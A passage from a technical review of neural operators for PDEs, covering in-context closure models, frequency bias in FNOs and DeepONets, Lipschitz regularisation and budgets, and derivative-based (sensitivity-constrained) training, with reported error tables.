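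Zebra, the best competitor on unforced flow, infers the viscosity from example trajectories. The model in Li, Zahr and colleagues (2026), *In-Context Learning for Multi-Fidelity Multiscale Model Closure*, also uses examples. For a new equation, it receives up to five pairs of solutions, each with a coarse solution that takes little compute and an accurate one. It then predicts the accurate solution of the problem of interest from the coarse one, without changing its weights.

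They tested it on eight families of conservation laws, where the parameter q₁ sets the strength of transport, and on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which describes unstable flame fronts. In that equation, β controls the damping of fine ripples, and the model doesn't receive β directly. The last column below gives the model's mean error divided by that of the coarse solution.

| Parameter | Values | Coarse solution, error | Model, error | Share remaining |
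|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₁, training range | 0.5 to 2.0 | 39.33% | 3.66% | 9% |
| q₁, below | 0.45 to 0.5 | 45.52% | 5.01% | 11% |
| q₁, above | 2.0 to 2.2 | 31.95% | 3.80% | 12% |
| β, training range | 0.070 to 0.085 | 29.23% | 4.39% | 15% |
| β, above | 0.085 to 0.100 | 17.70% | 4.63% | 26% |

The model's corrections became less effective outside the training range of β, where they left 26 per cent of the coarse error, up from 15 per cent inside it. The model's own error hardly changed, because the coarse solutions were more accurate there. The test extended beyond the training range by that range's full width, but this increased β by a factor of at most 1.18.

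The model's accuracy depends heavily on its examples. For Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equations within the training range, the error was 4.39 per cent with five correct examples and 9.37 per cent with one. When Li, Zahr and colleagues supplied examples from an equation with a different β, the error rose to 52 per cent. The model's extrapolation task is much easier than the one in Shi's experiment, because the model receives accurate solutions at the new parameter and a rough solution of the problem itself.

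### Waves with unseen frequencies

A network can fail outside its training data even when the true map is linear. Xie and Luo (2026), in *Frequency Bias and OOD Generalization in Neural Operators*, trained an FNO and a DeepONet on the wave equation

∂²u/∂t² = ∂/∂x ( c(x)² ∂u/∂x ), with u = 0 at both ends.

The inputs are the initial shape u₀ and the wave speed c at every point, and the output is the shape at a fixed later time. For a given c, the map is linear in u₀, so the output for a sum of two initial shapes is the sum of their outputs.

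The initial shapes in the training data were random sums of sine waves up to a cut-off frequency. The FNO had a relative L2 error of 19.9 per cent on new shapes of this kind. On shapes that included higher frequencies, its error was 135.6 per cent, which is worse than the 100 per cent error from predicting zero everywhere.

Linearity doesn't determine the response to the new frequencies, because the training shapes contain none of them and every linear response to them fits the data equally well. The flattest choice would ignore the new waves, but the FNO did not. When Xie and Luo raised the number of waves that its layers retain from 8 to 16 and then 32, the error at unseen frequencies rose from 129.8 per cent to 135.6 and then 146.7 per cent. They suggest that the training data don't constrain the additional weights well enough.

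The DeepONet had a higher error than the FNO within the training range, but its error grew more gradually at unseen frequencies. At those frequencies, most peaks and troughs in its predictions were still roughly in the right place, while the FNO's predictions had larger shifts and distortions.

Xie and Luo also tested wave speeds whose smoothness differed from that of the training examples. The FNO's error was 5.9 per cent, less than a third of its error in range. These problems must have been easier for it than those in range, so the low error is weak evidence that it extrapolates well in c.

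The two inputs also interact. If c is constant and the string has length 1, an initial sine wave with k half-waves has relative height cos(πkc) after one unit of time. The slope of this height in c can reach πk, which is about 6 for k = 2 and 63 for k = 20. The same change in wave speed can therefore have ten times the effect on the wave with k = 20, and a network trained only on waves with small k has no data on this steeper part of the map.

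## Networks trained to be smooth in the parameter

A network can also be trained explicitly to be smooth in the parameter, by adding a penalty on steepness. This tests whether implicit regularisation already makes the network smooth enough. If the penalty lowers the error at unseen parameters, ordinary training had left the network too steep. This is plausible, since the network that Khromov and Singh trained for 50,000 epochs was at least 2.2 times as steep as its training outputs required. If the penalty raises the error, it has probably flattened variation in the true map.

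### A penalty on steepness between shapes

In *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022) trained networks to represent three-dimensional shapes. Each network takes a position x and a code t, which acts as the parameter, and outputs the signed distance from x to the surface of a shape (negative inside, positive outside). In the simplest experiments, the training data contain only two shapes, such as a ring at t = 0 and a double ring at t = 1, and the network has to produce shapes for all other codes.

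Their penalty limits how much each layer can stretch a change in its input. If we measure a change by its largest entry, a layer can stretch it by at most the largest row sum of absolute values in its weight matrix. If the slopes of the activation functions never exceed 1, the product of these layer bounds is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. Liu and colleagues give every layer a trainable bound cᵢ and scale down any row whose sum exceeds it. With a bound of 2, for example, the row (3, −1) becomes (1.5, −0.5). The loss is

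misfit to the training shapes + α · c₁ · c₂ · … · cₗ.

The penalty depends only on the weights, so lowering it limits the steepness at every code, including codes far from the training data. Multiplying the layers' bounds also accounts for depth. Five layers with bounds of 2 can stretch a change 32-fold and ten such layers 1,024-fold, but an older penalty, the sum of the squared bounds, only rises from 20 to 40. In experiments, the older penalty had very different effects on five-layer and ten-layer networks at the same α, while the effect of the product was more consistent.

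The network's output must also change with position at a certain rate, because a signed distance changes by 1 per unit of distance from the surface. Liu and colleagues multiply the position by 100 before it enters the network, so a slope of about 0.01 in the rescaled position is enough. Without the rescaling, the required slope might have limited how smooth the network could become in the code.

The penalised network changed gradually from one shape to the other and continued smoothly a little beyond them. The ordinary network fitted the same two shapes but didn't produce a smooth transition, so ordinary training had left it steeper in t than fitting the data required. We can't tell from this which network was more accurate, because no equation defines the correct shape at t = 0.5.

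Liu and colleagues note that their results resemble linear interpolation, which isn't always what we want. Suppose a disc of radius 1 moves by 4 units as t goes from 0 to 1. At t = 0.5, linear interpolation gives the average of the first and last signed distance functions, which is at least 1 everywhere, so no point lies inside and the disc has vanished. The signed distance at any point changes by at most 4 per unit of t whether we interpolate linearly or slide the disc steadily, so a preference for low Lipschitz constants doesn't favour either. Liu and colleagues suggest including the Wasserstein distance in the measure of smoothness.

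In another test, they trained networks to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, then changed every entry of the code by 0.05 in a direction chosen to do damage. The signed distances changed by 0.06 on average in the ordinary network and 0.03 in the penalised one. Ordinary penalties on large weights reduced steepness less than the product penalty did. The largest squared steepness on the training data was 23.7 without a penalty, 21.2 with a penalty on squared weights, 17.4 with a penalty on absolute weights and 9.4 with the product penalty.

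The best evidence on accuracy comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues deleted half of each test chair and searched for the code whose surface best fitted the remaining points. The penalty reduced the average Chamfer distance, which measures the typical gap between the reconstructed and the true chair, from 0.0343 to 0.0013. The Hausdorff distance, which measures the largest gap, fell from 0.344 to 0.127. Ordinary training had therefore produced less smoothness than was useful, although part of the gain may come from an easier search, because gradient descent on the code gets stuck more easily if the output varies erratically, as happened in a small test with a circle and a star.

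The penalty slowed training by about 14 per cent in one of the two-dimensional tests. It adds no computation at prediction time, because the scaled weights can replace the original ones.

### Budgets and over-smoothing

Earlier methods fix the network's Lipschitz bound in advance. The bound then holds for every choice of weights, like the constraint in a learned proximal network, but the user has to choose it. When Liu and colleagues gave every layer a bound of 1.4, the network could fit one pair of shapes but not another. Over six layers, a bound of 1.4 per layer multiplies to about 7.5, while a bound of 2 would multiply to 64, so small changes to the layer bound can take a network from too smooth to too rough.

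Suppose the true map has slope 5 on an interval of length 1, and we limit the network's slope to at most 1 in magnitude. Across the interval, the true output changes by 5 and the network's by at most 1, so the errors at the two ends differ by at least 4. At least one of those errors is therefore 2 or more in magnitude, however much data we use.

A penalty adapts better to the data. Suppose the training parameters are the two ends of the interval, and the network is a straight line of slope K that splits the misfit evenly between them. Its mean squared error is (5 − K)²/4. If we add αK and minimise the sum, we get K = 5 − 2α. With α = 0.1 the slope is 4.8, and for a true slope of 1 it would be 0.8. The penalty removes the same small amount of slope in both cases, while a fixed limit of 1 works only for the second. (In a real network the flattening can be stronger, because the product of layer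 bounds overestimates the steepness.)

A single limit also works badly when the steepness varies a lot within one problem. For the vibrating string, a limit of about 6 on the slope with respect to the wave speed suits an initial wave with two half-waves but would flatten the response of one with twenty. The wave with twenty half-waves needs a limit of 63, which would hardly restrict the wave with two.

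More recent work treats the total bound as a budget. McGinnis, Shit and colleagues, in *Beyond Uniformity*, derive a total budget from the task and divide it unevenly among the weights, activation functions and input encodings. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Neural Fields with a Frequency-Lipschitz Curriculum for Sparse-View CT Reconstruction*, use an uneven budget to reconstruct medical scans from a small number of X-ray views. If the hidden layers have a total budget K, layer ℓ of L receives

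kₗ = K^βₗ, with βₗ proportional to exp(−ℓ/L).

The exponents add up to 1, so the layer bounds multiply to K. With K = 8 and three layers, the bounds are about 2.5, 2.0 and 1.6 instead of 2 each. This uneven split can change which functions the network learns, even though the overall limit on steepness stays the same.

Hu and colleagues calculate the final budget for each scan from a rough first reconstruction by comparing its steepest gradients with typical ones. A scan with sharp borders between bone and air therefore gets a larger budget than one of uniform soft tissue. The budget starts at 1 and grows over the first 80 per cent of training, so the network learns the coarse structure before the fine detail.

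The position and the rough reconstruction enter their network through separate first layers, so each input has its own Lipschitz bound. A learned operator could use the same design to limit steepness in τ without blurring the solution in space. However, both papers tested their budgets on images, and Hu and colleagues schedule smoothness in position, so these results are not direct evidence about solution maps.

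### Training on derivatives

For a solution map, we can often use the solver to compute the correct slope. Behroozi, Shen and Kifer (2025), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Fourier Neural Operators for Forward and Inverse Problems*, include this slope in the training data. Their loss has the form

average of |N(τᵢ) − S(τᵢ)|² + λ · average of |N′(τᵢ) − S′(τᵢ)|²,

where the primes denote derivatives with respect to the parameter. The second term rewards the correct slope, whether it is steep or gentle, so it doesn't flatten real variation as a Lipschitz penalty can.

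A network can predict values accurately and still get their slopes wrong. For example, an error of 0.01·sin(100τ) is never larger than 0.01, but its slope reaches 1. In a fluid-flow problem with two parameters, Behroozi and colleagues found that an ordinary FNO explained 99.7 per cent of the variation in the solutions but less than 4 per cent of the variation in their derivatives, so implicit regularisation alone hadn't given it the right response to the parameters. With derivative training, the figures were 99.4 and almost 99 per cent.

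Correcting the slopes did not always improve the solutions. For a damped wave equation with five parameters and 2,000 examples, ordinary training made the FNO smooth enough to interpolate but not to extrapolate. Inside the training range, the ordinary FNO left 1.4 per cent of the variation in the solutions unexplained, and the FNO with derivative training left 1.7 per cent. When the parameters were up to 40 per cent above that range, the figures were 47 and 9 per cent.

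With more parameters and fewer examples, derivative training also helped inside the range. In a version of Burgers' equation with 82 parameters, it lowered the relative L2 error from 3.9 to 0.9 per cent with 100 examples and from 2.8 to 0.7 per cent with 500. The linear case suggests why. To determine a linear map of 82 parameters plus a constant, we need either 83 solutions or one solution and all its derivatives with respect to the parameters.

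*Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling* (Behroozi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to parameters that are whole fields. If the input and output are both 64 × 64 grids, the derivative has almost 17 million entries per example. Each training step therefore compares the derivatives at only a random selection of output points. The relative weight of the two loss terms is also trainable.

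They tested three problems:

- a substance that drifts and spreads out, with random initial concentrations and flow velocities
- a turbulent flow, with random initial vorticity and forcing
- a tsunami off Japan, where the parameter is the deformation of the sea floor

One tsunami test used earthquakes centred inside the region that the training data covered, and another used earthquakes further south. The table gives the FNO's relative L2 error with the smallest and largest training sets.

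| Problem | Examples | Ordinary training | With derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift and spreading | 100 | 140% | 18% |
| Drift and spreading | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| Turbulent flow | 100 | 130% | 15% |
| Turbulent flow | 1,000 | 6.9% | 2.9% |
| Tsunami, inside the region | 200 | 59% | 13% |
| Tsunami, inside the region | 1,200 | 7.1% | 1.1% |
| Tsunami, outside the region | 200 | 75% | 25% |
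| Tsunami, outside the region | 1,200 | 13% | 3.5% |

With 100 examples, the ordinary FNO did worse than predicting zero everywhere. In the first two problems, derivative training reduced the error about eightfold with 100 examples but only about twofold with 1,000. The improvement was less regular for the tsunami. Inside the region, derivative training reduced the error by a factor of 4.5 with 200 examples, 1.8 with 700 and 6.5 with 1,200, but with 700 examples it slightly increased the mean absolute error. DeepONets and a wavelet-based neural operator improved by about as much as the FNO.

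The gains were larger when Behroozi and colleagues used the networks to work backwards from a solution to the input that produced it. With 1,000 examples of turbulent flow, the error in the recovered initial vorticity fell from 47 to 6.1 per cent. The search for the input uses the network's derivatives at every step, so inaccurate derivatives send it in the wrong direction even when the predicted solutions are good.

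Correct slopes also matter when a network repeatedly receives its own output as input, because they determine how much each step amplifies earlier errors. In another turbulent-flow test, networks trained on the first 12.5 seconds predicted 25 seconds, one step at a time. Derivative training lowered the FNO's final error from 27.6 to 8.6 per cent.

### The gaps between training parameters

Behroozi and colleagues argue that derivative training limits the network's Lipschitz constant. If the network's slope differs from the true slope by at most ε′ at every parameter, then K is at most L + ε′. The inequality is correct, but the loss measures the mismatch only at training parameters. They assume that a small mismatch on enough training data implies a small mismatch everywhere, and acknowledge that this assumption is strong.

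It can fail even if the network fits the training data perfectly. Suppose the training parameters are again 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1. The derivative term excludes the earlier wave sin(10πτ), which is steepest at these parameters. But sin²(10πτ) has zero value and zero slope at all of them, and equals 1 halfway between. Adding this function to a perfect network keeps both terms of the loss at zero, but the error at the midpoints becomes 1 and the Lipschitz constant can rise by about 31.

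An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that penalising steepness at a few parameter values can make a network steep between them. They trained a network on a cat at t = 0 and a circle at t = 1, and penalised any slope in t at 1/3 and 2/3. The network became flat at these two values and made almost the whole change between 0 and 1/3. The shape had to change somewhere, so the penalty pushed the change away from the points where it was applied. Training on slopes from a solver doesn't create this pressure, because those slopes agree with the solutions. But the loss still allows oscillations between training points, so derivative training depends on implicit regularisation to avoid them.

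If something does limit the second derivatives, we can calculate how much the slopes help. Suppose the second derivative of the difference between the network and the true map is at most 4 in size, and the training parameters are h apart. At a distance d beyond the last training parameter, the error is at most 2d(d + h) if the network matches the true values exactly at the training parameters, and at most 2d² if it also matches the slopes there. For d = 0.1, these limits are 0.12 and 0.02 when h = 0.5, and 0.04 and 0.02 when h = 0.1. Slopes therefore help most when the training parameters are far apart, which is consistent with the large gains with few examples.

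### The cost of derivative data

Derivative training requires a solver that can compute derivatives. For the turbulent flow and the tsunami, Behroozi and colleagues used an adjoint method, which works backwards in time from an output and gives that output's derivative with respect to every input value at once. Estimating these derivatives by changing one input value at a time would take 4,096 additional simulations for a 64 × 64 field. Computing the derivatives increased data generation time by 27 to 35 per cent. With 1,000 examples, the FNO also took a little over 60 per cent longer to train.

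The extra time could instead be used for more ordinary examples. For drift and spreading, 500 examples with derivatives gave an error of 5.5 per cent, close to the 5.1 per cent from 1,000 ordinary examples, and took 20 per cent less time in total. The saving was much larger for turbulent flow, where 200 examples with derivatives slightly outperformed 1,000 ordinary ones in less than a third of the time. For the tsunami, 700 examples with derivatives took about as long as 1,200 ordinary ones, but reduced the error from 7.1 to 6.2 per cent inside the training region and from 13 to 8 per cent outside it.
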